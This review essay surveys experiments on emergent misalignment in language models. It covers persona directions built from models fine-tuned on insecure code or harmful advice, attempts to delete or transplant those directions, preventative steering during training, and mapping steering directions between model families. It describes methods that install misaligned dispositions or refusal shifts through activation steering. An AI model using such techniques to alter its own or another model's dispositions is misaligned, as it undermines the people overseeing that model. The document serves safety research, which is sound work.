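Nadaf tested the edited models on prewritten answers instead of having them write their own. The measure was a log-probability margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. This margin is on the same scale as the one in the medical test. The ordinary model's average margin was −79, so it strongly favoured the aligned answers.

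In the first edit, Nadaf tested whether a bad disposition can be separated from the ability to portray bad characters. He took a direction for being a misaligned assistant, removed the part it shared with quoting a villain, and deleted what remained from the untouched model. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 points, and a similar margin for villain dialogue and other bad-character text on request fell by 0.46. If anything, the edit damaged the ability more than the disposition, though the difference was within the noise.

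The second edit deleted the persona subspace from three adapters that another team had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each adapter had raised the margin by about 30 points, but the edit lowered it by 0.15 points at most. The subspace made up only 0.3% of each adapter's weight change, so the edit removed little.

For the third edit, Nadaf deleted the subspace from six matrices of the untouched model, two at each of the three layers. Injecting the persona direction into the edited model raised the margin as readily as before.

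### Suppression and removal

Nadaf proposes this last procedure as a test for any claimed repair. A repaired model may have lost the bad trait (removal) or may only have stopped showing it (suppression). After removal, bringing the trait back should take a stronger push, and each increase in strength should have less effect. The researcher also has to rebuild the direction from the repaired model, in case the trait now lies along a different one.

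The third edit failed by every measure. The margin passed a threshold of four points above its starting value at strength 0.15, both with and without the edit, and it rose about 21% faster in the edited model as strength increased. The rebuilt direction lay about 97% inside the deleted subspace and worked as well as the original, while a random direction never raised the margin to the threshold.

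This result was nearly inevitable. The edit stopped six matrices from writing along the direction, but injection adds the direction from outside, and the edit did not change how later layers read it. The model's other 90 matrices of the same kind could also still write along the direction, so it reappeared without any retraining.

The test also sets a very high standard because it compares the edited model with the ordinary assistant. A misaligned model restored exactly to its clean original would need the same push as that original, so it would count as merely suppressed. To pass, a repair has to make a model harder to corrupt than it was before the harmful training. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model has lost the capacity for a persona, but it is too strict for the second edit, the only one that tried to remove a trained trait.

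A four-point rise in the margin also represents little return to bad behaviour. At the same strength, 0.15, only 0.3% of the untouched model's written answers were misaligned. In another of Nadaf's experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data from four subjects raised the margin by 38 points, but the judge found only 1% of that model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the margin by 44 points, and the judge found 27% of the answers misaligned. The margin evidently responds to many changes besides misalignment.

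Nadaf prefers the margin because the judge can miss small effects. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material, which should have been safer. This is a fair reason to report margins for small effects, but a claim that a disposition survives an edit also needs evidence from written answers.

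Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt that invites the bad behaviour, and the margin rose. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the margin passed the threshold, so this result adds little.

Editing a different subspace might work better. The three adapters' weight changes were concentrated in eight directions, which also contained 17% of the weight change from a new harmful fine-tune, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. When Nadaf blocked weight changes along these directions during training, the margin fell by 0.54 points, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, while the margin for portraying bad characters fell from 9.3 to 3.5. Nadaf did not try deleting these directions after training, so the weight edits are known to fail for only one choice of subspace.

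Retraining can also suppress a trait without removing it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) notes that Wang and colleagues thought retraining GPT-4o on correct health advice had mainly suppressed its misalignment. The retrained model still tended to write insecure code, which fits this view.

Further training is a more practical test of whether a repair lasts. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this test on Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained one version of each model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints to wrong answers, and another on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They repaired the models in several ways, then trained them again on either the data that had caused the problem or ordinary reasoning examples.

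In gpt-oss-20b, hints flipped 70% of the cheating model's otherwise correct answers, compared with 26% for the original model. Fine-tuning on correct answers lowered this to 6%, but He and colleagues found that such repairs were often easy to undo. Their method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, lowered the figure to 2%. In the broadly misaligned models, this repair was much harder to reverse than one made by ordinary fine-tuning. For cheating in Qwen3-4B, however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against extensive retraining to cheat.

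## A misalignment persona moved between sibling models

Nadaf added a persona direction to the same model it had come from. In the most direct test of a transplant so far, Drake and Eberstadt moved one between versions of Qwen2.5-32B that share only their pretraining. It worked only weakly, with about 3% of the recipients' answers misaligned. The direction had almost no effect on the ordinary Qwen assistant, even though another vector of the same length made more than 10% of that assistant's answers misaligned.

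### One transplant each way

Qwen2.5-32B comes as a base model and as an assistant, which Alibaba made by instruction-training the base model. Drake and Eberstadt trained a rank-32 adapter on insecure code for each version, then asked both fine-tuned models the eight general questions that Betley's team had used. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones, as Soligo's team had done.

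They added the assistant-side direction to the untouched base model, and the base-side direction to an assistant with an adapter trained on *secure* code. Neither recipient had gone through the harmful fine-tuning. They made the additions between layers 49 and 53 of 64 and collected 2,000 answers from each steered model.

| Recipient | Misaligned with the persona direction | With a random direction | With no steering |
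|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71 (3.55%) | 18 (0.90%) | 11 (0.55%) |
| Assistant with secure-code adapter | 67 (3.35%) | 1 (0.05%) | 3 (0.15%) |

The misaligned answers were spread over all eight questions. An unrelated direction, for sentiment, produced only 0.38% misaligned answers at the same length. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the transplant with directions from three more fine-tuning runs, the rate was 2.83 ± 0.26%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They left out a fourth run because its model gave one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to build a direction from. The 2.83% therefore applies only when the source model has the trait.

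This test is somewhat circular, because the answers used to build the direction came from the same eight questions. On twenty new questions, 6.3% of the steered base model's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% for a random direction and 3.8% with no steering. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.005), but the steered rate is less than double either of the other rates.

This is a small success, since 2.83% is about one answer in 35 and random directions alone produce more than a third of that rate. The exact figure is also somewhat uncertain. In a blind check of 200 answers, half of them from the transplant, the human rater agreed with only 60 of the 80 that the judge had marked as misaligned. But false alarms can't easily explain the gap between the transplant and the random directions, because the same judge scored both.

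The rate was low partly because the trait was weak in the assistant-side source models, which gave only 2.9 to 5.5% misaligned answers in the three further runs. The transplant therefore reproduced a fair share of the trait. Increasing the strength did not help much, and coherence fell steeply. Even at the strength used, more than a quarter of the base model's answers were incoherent, since counting only coherent answers raises its misalignment rate from 3.55% to 4.92%.

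### The assistant that did not respond

Drake and Eberstadt built a second vector by the standard persona-vector method, without using any misaligned model. They had the ordinary assistant write 1,000 answers under evil system prompts and 1,000 under ethical ones, then kept the 479 evil and 996 ethical answers that were coherent and showed the requested character. This evil vector affected the assistant very differently from the insecure-code direction.

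| Recipient | Insecure-code direction | Evil vector | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.55% | 3.88% | 0.9% |
| Assistant with secure-code adapter | 3.35% | 1.12% | At most 0.05% |
| Ordinary assistant | 0% | 11.50% | 0% |

Both vectors had the same length in the ordinary assistant. The insecure-code direction produced no misaligned answers in 800, and one in 800 on the new questions. Making it 1.5 times as long raised the rate only to 1%, while the share of coherent answers fell to 38%. The rows are less directly comparable with each other, because the researchers chose the evil vector's strength separately for each recipient, and the ordinary assistant tolerated twice the strength that the others did.

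The first row is also a transplant, since the evil vector came from the assistant and worked in the base model. On the new questions it gave 7.5%, compared with 2.6% for a random direction. So a persona can move between siblings without a misaligned source model, and this worked at least as well as using one.

The insecure-code direction comes from a fine-tuned version of the assistant, yet it fails in the assistant itself. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but have not tested, that the direction contains components specific to the fine-tuned model that do not signal misalignment in the parent. The evil vector avoids this problem because they built it in the parent. Their explanation is plausible, since Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that an assistant responds best to its own vectors. In Apertus, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on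 the finished assistant.

But the explanation doesn't account for the base model, which hadn't been through the code training either and still responded. Perhaps a base model is easier to push into a bad character because it has no trained assistant character to overcome. The secure-code recipient could fit this idea, since training on plain code had moved its activations largely back towards the base model's. But an assistant that Drake and Eberstadt had fully fine-tuned on insecure code doesn't seem to fit. Its activations had moved further the same way, yet adding the persona direction never made more than 0.25% of its answers misaligned.

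A useful next test would be to build an evil vector inside the insecure-code model, using contrasting system prompts, and add it to the ordinary assistant. If the vector failed there, the fine-tuned model would be the likely problem. If it worked, the difference would come from how the researchers had built the two directions.

### How much the directions overlap

The base-side and assistant-side directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.80. This falls to about 0.31 after whitening, which corrects for directions in which all of a model's activations vary strongly.

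Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly the activations vary in each direction. Whitening replaces each trait direction d with

Σ^(−1/2) d

and then takes the cosine as usual. In the simplest case, this means dividing each number by its typical spread. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first with a spread of 10 and the second with a spread of 1. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

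Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on four kinds of harmful data: insecure code, and bad medical, financial and sports advice.

| Directions compared | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, separate training runs | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Insecure code, base side and assistant side | 0.31 |
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| The other five pairs of training data | 0.03 to 0.12 |
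| Insecure code and the evil vector | 0.07 to 0.17 |

The first row shows how much of the difference comes from random variation between training runs. The values in the rows below are far lower, so different harmful datasets lead to largely different directions. The directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after.

A low overlap doesn't prevent a transplant. The evil vector and the insecure-code direction worked about equally well in the base model, although they overlap little. This would be expected if many directions can produce the same behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue. The cosine is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular transplant will work.

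The overlap looks much higher in some other studies. Soligo and colleagues reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different datasets, and the three adapters that Nadaf compared also shifted activations in nearly the same direction. All of those datasets contained bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that they cluster because they share a format, in which a user asks for advice. A related study of misalignment caused by aligned training data, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), also found directions specific to each domain and no single "evilness" vector. Shared format can't fully explain the high overlap, since Drake and Eberstadt found little overlap even among their three advice datasets. Whitening explains some of their low overlap, as the financial and sports figures show.

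Harmful text alone does not seem to give a useful direction. Drake and Eberstadt had the ordinary assistant read bad and good medical advice on the same 500 questions and took the difference in its activations. They did something similar for finance and sports. Adding these directions to the base model produced about 2% misaligned answers on the eight questions, compared with 0.75 to 1% for random directions. None passed the test the researchers had set in advance, and none did better than chance on the new questions. Nadaf's direction, which did work, came from telling the model that the *speaker* was reckless while keeping the text the same. Reading bad advice may not lead a model to represent a bad adviser strongly enough to give a useful direction.

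### Removal with a model's own direction

The insecure-code models had too little misalignment to test removal well, so Drake and Eberstadt used an assistant they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They ablated several directions from it while it answered.

| Direction ablated | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| The medical model's own | 9.8% |
| Random | About 22% |
| Insecure code | No reduction |
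| Evil vector (second run) | 27.3% |

The second run started at 21.0% misalignment, and ablating the model's own direction reduced this to 10.1%. Ablating that direction at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but made the text less coherent.

Ablating the evil vector at every layer also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, to 7.6%, but only by making the model less coherent. Just 26% of its answers were still coherent prose, and about 29% of those were misaligned, the same share as before the ablation.

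The evil vector was therefore the best of these directions at installing misalignment, but it did not help remove it. The medical direction halved misalignment in its own model, but when Drake and Eberstadt added it to the base model, it clearly beat the controls only at the highest strength they tried. A model may have many directions that can install a trait, but removing the trait requires the particular directions that training made the model use.

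*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports the same dependence in another model family. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own direction lowered this rate, but ablating a direction from a version of the same model trained on insecure code significantly raised it.

In one exception, which Nadaf recounts, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model and ablated it from two others with different training data. This removed 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other. All three models had learned from bad advice, and their directions were much more alike. A direction from one model may therefore remove a trait from another when both acquired it in similar ways.

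A sibling's direction can also help if it strengthens a good trait instead of deleting a bad one. Herbster and colleagues built an honesty vector in the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B and used it in a version they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another, which still left about half the misalignment in place. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, honesty rose from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. The vector pushed towards behaviour the original model already had, so it did not have to match whatever the harmful training had added.

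### Adapters and full fine-tuning

The source model must show a trait before the trait can be transplanted, and whether it does can depend on how it was trained. This is clearest in the single-run results for the assistant.

| Training data | Rank-32 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |

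Drake and Eberstadt found a similar average gap over four more runs on insecure code. However, one of the adapter runs stayed at 0.1%, so even the adapter doesn't reliably produce the trait. The gap remained when they trained both kinds of model with the same software and learning rate. Full fine-tuning did teach the model to write insecure code.

They explain the difference as a shortcut that a small adapter takes because it has limited room to learn exactly when and how to write insecure code. Giving the model a generally malicious character is an easier way to make such code more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the narrow skill directly. In a test that supports this explanation, moving the ordinary assistant's activations slightly towards the persona lowered its prediction error on insecure code more than on secure code, while a random direction had almost no effect.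 After full fine-tuning, moving along the persona barely changed the error, as expected if the model no longer needed the shortcut.

The adapter's rank seems to matter in the same way. Misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. However, the rank-64 adapters fitted the training data better, so the amount of learning may explain part of the trend. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and caused no misalignment.

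Drake and Eberstadt also tested saved checkpoints to see whether full fine-tuning had made the model malicious early on and corrected this later. They found no such phase. After 11 training steps, when most answers were still prose, only 6 of 800 were misaligned.

Full fine-tuning is not safe in general. Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment under both methods, perhaps because giving harmful advice is already close to being a harmful character. The contrast between the methods may also be specific to this model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, adapters trained on insecure code produced at most about 2% misaligned answers at every rank, so full fine-tuning had little misalignment to reduce.

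### Steering during training

Drake and Eberstadt tried to limit misalignment from full fine-tuning on bad medical advice by steering models away from the medical persona direction, but misalignment increased. They subtracted a multiple of the direction at three layers throughout training and switched the steering off before testing. Averaged over three training runs at each size, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% at 7 billion parameters and from 19.2% to 28.4% at 32 billion.

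The rise appeared in all six runs. Subtracting random directions of the same length lowered misalignment, to between 15.5% and 19.4% in the smaller model and to 12.0% on average in the larger one. So steering during training seems to weaken learning in general, and the persona direction raised misalignment despite this.

Steering the 32B model *towards* the persona while it trained on insecure code did not install the persona. Over three full fine-tuning runs, 12 of 2,400 answers were misaligned, the same number as without steering. The share of coherent code that was insecure fell slightly, from 19.5% to 15.9%. Adding a direction during training may therefore have no lasting effect, even if the direction can produce the trait while it is applied.

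Both results fit with preventative steering, which adds a bad trait's vector during training to keep the model from learning the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested that method independently by training adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of harmful data. With bad medical advice, the evil vector cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.75% to 0.17%. It also reduced the narrow behaviour, harmful answers to medical questions, from 51.7% to 29.7%. But with insecure code, the narrow behaviour stayed at about 51%.

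Some other experiments deleted a persona direction during training instead of adding or subtracting it. Their results belong in the same comparison.

| Operation during training | Model, method and data | Misaligned without it | Misaligned with it | With a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add evil vector (Kaczér and colleagues) | 7B, adapter, medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Add persona (Drake and Eberstadt) | 32B, full, code | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
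| Subtract persona (Drake and Eberstadt) | 7B, full, medical | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Subtract persona (Drake and Eberstadt) | 32B, full, medical | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
| Delete persona (Drake and Eberstadt) | 32B, adapter, code | 5.1% | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Delete persona subspace (Nadaf) | 14B, adapter, financial | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The toy calculation for preventative steering can reconcile them if it is extended to cover subtraction. Suppose the harmful data fits best when the activations extend a total of t along the persona direction, and the software adds s during training. Training then moves the model's own contribution, c, to t − s, and c remains when the steering stops. If t is 3, subtracting 3 during training (s = −3) leaves c at 6, twice as far towards the persona as training without steering.

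Deletion, by contrast, gives later layers a value of 0 along the direction whatever c is, so changing c doesn't improve the fit and training doesn't push it up or down. The model must fit the data in some other way. With insecure code, it can do this by learning the narrow skill, most of which survived in Drake and Eberstadt's models.

The calculation also fits the finding that training on code failed to install misalignment. Full fine-tuning on code hardly uses the persona, so t is close to zero. Adding the direction then makes c negative, and a model that was already well behaved remains so.

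It is only a rough model, because training can also use other directions and may stop before it has fully compensated. It predicts that stronger subtraction causes more misalignment. This held in the first 7B run, where the misalignment rate rose from 24.0% to 37.8% and then 51.2% as the strength increased. But in the 32B run with two strengths, the weaker one produced slightly more misalignment, at 33.5% against 31.3%. A sharper test would be to subtract the persona while training on harmless data. If compensation is the cause, that training should still produce some misalignment.

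Drake and Eberstadt agree that training compensates for the subtraction, but think the result depends on the data. In their view, the persona is a shortcut when the data is insecure code, so removing it forces the model to learn the narrow skill. When the data is bad medical advice, they think the persona is part of a solution spread over many directions, and training counteracts the subtraction. They did find that the medical misalignment was spread out. When they kept only the largest components of the weight change and then added more, misalignment returned gradually.

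Nadaf argues that the operation matters rather than the data, citing the fall from 21.4% to 9.8% as a case where deletion worked on medical advice. But that ablation was on the finished model, so it doesn't show what deletion does during training. Nadaf's own experiment is better evidence, because deleting the persona subspace during training brought misalignment to zero even though financial advice is openly harmful, like medical advice. However, that experiment used an adapter. Deleting the medical direction during *full* fine-tuning on medical advice would distinguish the two explanations, since only Drake and Eberstadt's allows that it could backfire.

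Preventative steering can stop a model from improving during reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve maths problems by rewarding correct answers, which raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added the evil vector at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. One likely reason is that the model learns from answers it writes itself, which the vector also affects, whereas the training answers in ordinary fine-tuning are fixed.

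Another approach leaves the activations alone and penalises the model for strengthening the trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first used a sparse autoencoder to find features of Llama-3.1-8B that could both install misalignment and repair it. During fine-tuning, they compared each feature with its value in the original model and added a penalty only when it moved in the harmful direction:

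penalty = λ × (movement in the harmful direction)²

λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the data. Across six kinds of harmful training data, misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by only about 4%. This is a much better result than Chen's team got by penalising movement along a single evil vector. The use of several features, each tested for both installation and removal, may explain the improvement.

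The protection did not always last. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the harmful fine-tuning for much longer, misalignment came back despite the penalty, apparently through other features or layers.

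## Directions carried between unrelated model families

Drake and Eberstadt could copy a direction between siblings unchanged because the two models share their axes, at least roughly. Llama and Qwen models have no common training run, and their activations often don't even have the same number of dimensions, so researchers have to translate a direction before adding it. Translated directions do steer the recipient, typically with between a third and nine tenths of the effect of a direction built in the recipient itself. But most of these experiments transferred directions for things like truthfulness, mood, refusal, languages or topics such as gardening, and very few concerned character.

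### A linear map between two models

The most direct translation is a linear map. A researcher runs models A and B on the same ordinary text, pairs up their activations, and finds the matrix M and offset b that best predict one from the other:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits maps of this kind between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using 12,800 sentences and half-sentences from Wikipedia. The text has no trait labels, so a trait direction can transfer only if both models represent the trait along directions that ordinary text also aligns.

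Steering moves an activation from h_A to h_A + d. The map sends the first point to M h_A + b and the second to M h_A + M d + b. The offset cancels when we subtract, so the translated steering direction is

d_B = M d

A probe works differently. It is a direction w for *reading* a trait, and its score is the dot product w·h_A. In model B there is no h_A to read, so the researcher has to estimate one with a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting gives

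w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change their ranking. The translated probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped.

Suppose model B has the same two features as model A but stores the first one ten times larger, so (a₁, a₂) in A becomes (10a₁, a₂) in B. The steering direction (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), since B needs a bigger push on its first number. The probe (1, 1) computes a₁ + a₂ in A, and it must become (0.1, 1) to compute the same sum in B. Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give (10, 1), which computes 100a₁ + a₂ and gives the second feature almost no weight. Steering directions and probes transform the same way only when the map is a pure rotation.

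Mixing up the two rules also hurts transfer in real models. When the researchers used the steering rule to transfer probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance performance, compared with 86 to 91% under the correct rule. When they used the probe rule to transfer steering directions out of Gemma, the directions had almost no effect or pushed slightly the wrong way.

### How much of the effect survives

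The study compared each translated direction with the recipient's own difference-of-means direction. It scaled every direction to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount, so that none could score better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness, it measured the gap between the model's scores for the true answer and the highest-scoring false answer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading questions. For sentiment, it measured the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

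| Source → recipient | Truthfulness effect kept | Sentiment effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 64% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69% | 81% |

Translated probes did better than steering directions. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the trait above a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing. In all twelve cases the translated probe kept 81 to 91% of the recipient's own above-chance AUROC, and in eleven it kept more than the steering direction did. I put limited weight on that count because AUROC overstates a probe's performance near the top of its scale. On a scale without a ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79% and did better than steering directions in nine cases. The twelve cases also involve only three models, and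 nine of the twelve were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

Even within one model, a direction can detect a trait well but steer it poorly, or the reverse. The best truthfulness probe in each model steered only 21 to 64% as well as the difference of means. Gemma's own difference of means barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet adding it still changed the answers' scores. A translated direction that detects a trait perfectly may therefore install it poorly.

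It's a little surprising that steering survived this well, because the maps themselves were poor. On the truthfulness texts they predicted only 13 to 26% of the variation in the recipient's activations. Averaging probably explains much of this. Write e for the error that the map makes on a particular text:

h_B = M h_A + b + e

Taking the average with the trait minus the average without it gives

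d_B = M d_A + (average e with the trait − average e without it)

A map can translate a difference of means decently even if it translates individual activations badly. When the means of two groups are taken over hundreds of examples and subtracted, errors unrelated to the trait cancel, and only errors that differ systematically between the groups remain.

A translated direction can also work without resembling the recipient's own. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own direction, but still had 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's direction seems to lie in components that don't affect sentiment. Cases like this are expected if, as Venkatesh and Kurapath argue, many different vectors can produce the same behaviour.

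Both of those measures use scores instead of written answers, and a gap between two scores can widen without changing which answer the model gives. A third direction in the study, called "unknown", avoids this problem. It points from questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of six attempts to questions that it never got right. Adding a model's own version turned 18 to 44% more of its uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know", compared with 1 to 9% more for random directions. Translated versions achieved 30 to 79% of the gain. A readiness to admit ignorance is fairly close to a character trait, so this may be the most relevant result in the study. However, the direction strengthened a habit that all three models had, since they already declined to answer 57 to 78% of the questions. It mostly separates questions they would have declined anyway from ones they could answer.

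### Anchor prompts

The second method needs no fitted map. Moschella and colleagues described words by their angles to 300 reference words. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) does the same for directions, using 300 reference prompts called anchors.

Each model processes all the anchors. Let aᵢ be its activation at the end of anchor i and μ the average over all 300. Subtracting the average and scaling to length 1 gives

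rᵢ = (aᵢ − μ) / ‖aᵢ − μ‖

A trait direction v, also scaled to length 1, then has one coordinate per anchor:

cᵢ = rᵢ · v

Every model yields a list of 300 coordinates however long its activations are, so Kim and Han can average the lists from several source models. To rebuild the direction in a new model, they add up that model's own anchor activations, weighted by the averaged coordinates:

v_new = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + … + c₃₀₀r₃₀₀

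The recipient never sees an example of the trait. In the earlier toy case, the raw copy pointed the wrong way because the second model had its first two positions swapped. Suppose three anchors give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the first model, and therefore (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the second. For simplicity, this example skips subtracting the average. The first model's direction, about (0.71, 0, −0.71), has coordinates 0.71, 0 and −0.71 relative to its anchors. Applying those coordinates to the second model's anchors gives the correct direction, (0, 0.71, −0.71).

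In practice, anchors span at most 300 of the several thousand dimensions in an activation, so any part of the original vector outside that span is lost. Prompts also tend to differ most along a few strong directions, which the rebuilt vector exaggerates.

Kim and Han tested ten behaviours in five model families. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates among Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, but only 0.19 between those four and Gemma 2 9B.

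| Behaviour | Similarity among the four | Similarity to Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 to 0.89 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Toxicity | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Maths | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.41 to 0.72 | −0.11 to −0.03 |

The high figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Kim and Han picked the layer in each model that made the similarities largest. Anchor coordinates also give the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Whitening does the opposite, and it sharply lowered the similarity between Drake and Eberstadt's two sibling models.

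Some of the behaviours also don't quite match their names. The toxicity direction is the difference between toxic internet comments and news stories, and the maths direction is the difference between school maths problems and exam questions on other subjects. Two models could easily represent distinctions like these in similar ways without representing any disposition similarly.

The low figures for Gemma may be due more to the method than to the model. Fitted maps carried directions into Gemma 3 with 44 to 72% of the native effect, and the carried sentiment directions looked so unlike Gemma's own partly because Gemma's had a large irrelevant component. If Gemma 2 has a similar component, it would affect raw angles to anchors, but a fitted map can partly correct for it. Nobody seems to have tried both methods on the same Gemma model.

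The probing and steering study also found evidence for a shared geometry by fitting maps that could only rotate or reflect, not stretch. In ten of the twelve cases, these maps carried probes about as well as the unrestricted maps did. Both exceptions involved carrying sentiment into Gemma. McCann found that a rotation accounted for the difference between copies of one tiny model, and something roughly similar seems to hold between families for the few concepts tested.

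### Recognising a behaviour and steering it

Detection worked very well outside Gemma. Kim and Han trained classifiers on the source models' anchor coordinates and applied them to a family left out of training. The AUROC averaged 0.95 over ten behaviours and the four similar families, and was about 1.00 for sycophancy and toxicity. Classification accuracy across the ten behaviours was 83%, but only 16% in Gemma. Cutting the anchors from 300 to 75 made almost no difference.

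But every activation came from the end of a prompt, so detecting sycophancy here means identifying the kind of text the model has just read. The activations can indicate that a prompt invites flattery even if the model doesn't tend to flatter.

Kim and Han reported steering results for only six of the ten behaviours, all in Mistral. The six did not include sycophancy or toxicity. They rebuilt the directions from the other four families and added them at strengths from −5 to +5. Refusal has three rows below because they tested it on three sets of prompts.

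| Measure | Carried, −5 | No steering | Carried, +5 | Mistral's own, +5 | Random, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 64% | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 22% | 33% | 65% | 54% | 47% |
| Refusal, XSTest | 54% | 86% | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Positive sentiment (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Anger minus joy (−1 to 1) | −0.73 | −0.51 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.63 |
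| Gender-biased answers | 32% | 25% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Race-biased answers | 44% | 25% | 44% | 55% | 46% |
| Maths problems solved | 4% | 64% | 3% | 7% | 14% |

The carried directions shifted refusal, sentiment and emotion as intended. Bias rose whether the carried direction was meant to increase or decrease it, and a random direction raised it about as much. Strong steering of any kind ruined maths performance.

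The abstract's headline figure, a 0.46 rise in refusals, is the difference on XSTest between steering against refusal (54%) and steering towards it (100%). Compared with unsteered Mistral, the gain was 14 points. The JailbreakBench result is more impressive. Refusals nearly doubled, rising by 32 points, although a random direction accounted for 14 of those points. Any answer that a safety classifier marks as safe counts as a refusal, so harmless rambling would count too. Of the 300 anchors, 80 were safety prompts, including 20 from XSTest, so refusal had better coverage than most traits would get. Kim and Han did check that no anchor duplicated an evaluation prompt.

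On WildJailbreak and XSTest, subtracting the direction changed refusals more than adding it did, but Mistral already refused most of those requests, so its refusal rate couldn't rise much. On JailbreakBench, where the rate could rise further, adding the direction had the larger effect. These results therefore don't show that removing a trait works better than installing one.

For sentiment and emotion, the carried direction moved Mistral a little under half as far as Mistral's own direction did over the full range of strengths. That is less than the fitted maps achieved for sentiment, though the comparison is rough because Kim and Han didn't match the side effects.

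A refusal direction from four unrelated assistants worked in Mistral, even though Du found that the base Llama's refusal direction hardly worked in the finished Llama. The likely reason is that all the assistants had learned to refuse, while the base Llama hadn't. A transplant may therefore depend more on whether both models have the trait than on whether they share an ancestor.

### Languages, formats and topics

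Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, mapped activations between models of different sizes within the same family. These models' activations also differ in dimension, but the models share a tokenizer and training data, so mapping between them should be easier than mapping across families. They trained the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back changed it.

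They then built a direction for each of twenty European languages by subtracting the average activation on English from the average activation on that language. They transferred these directions between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and counted how often the steered model answered English prompts in the target language.

| Language | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B |
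|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Hungarian | 2% | 1% | 72% | 6% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

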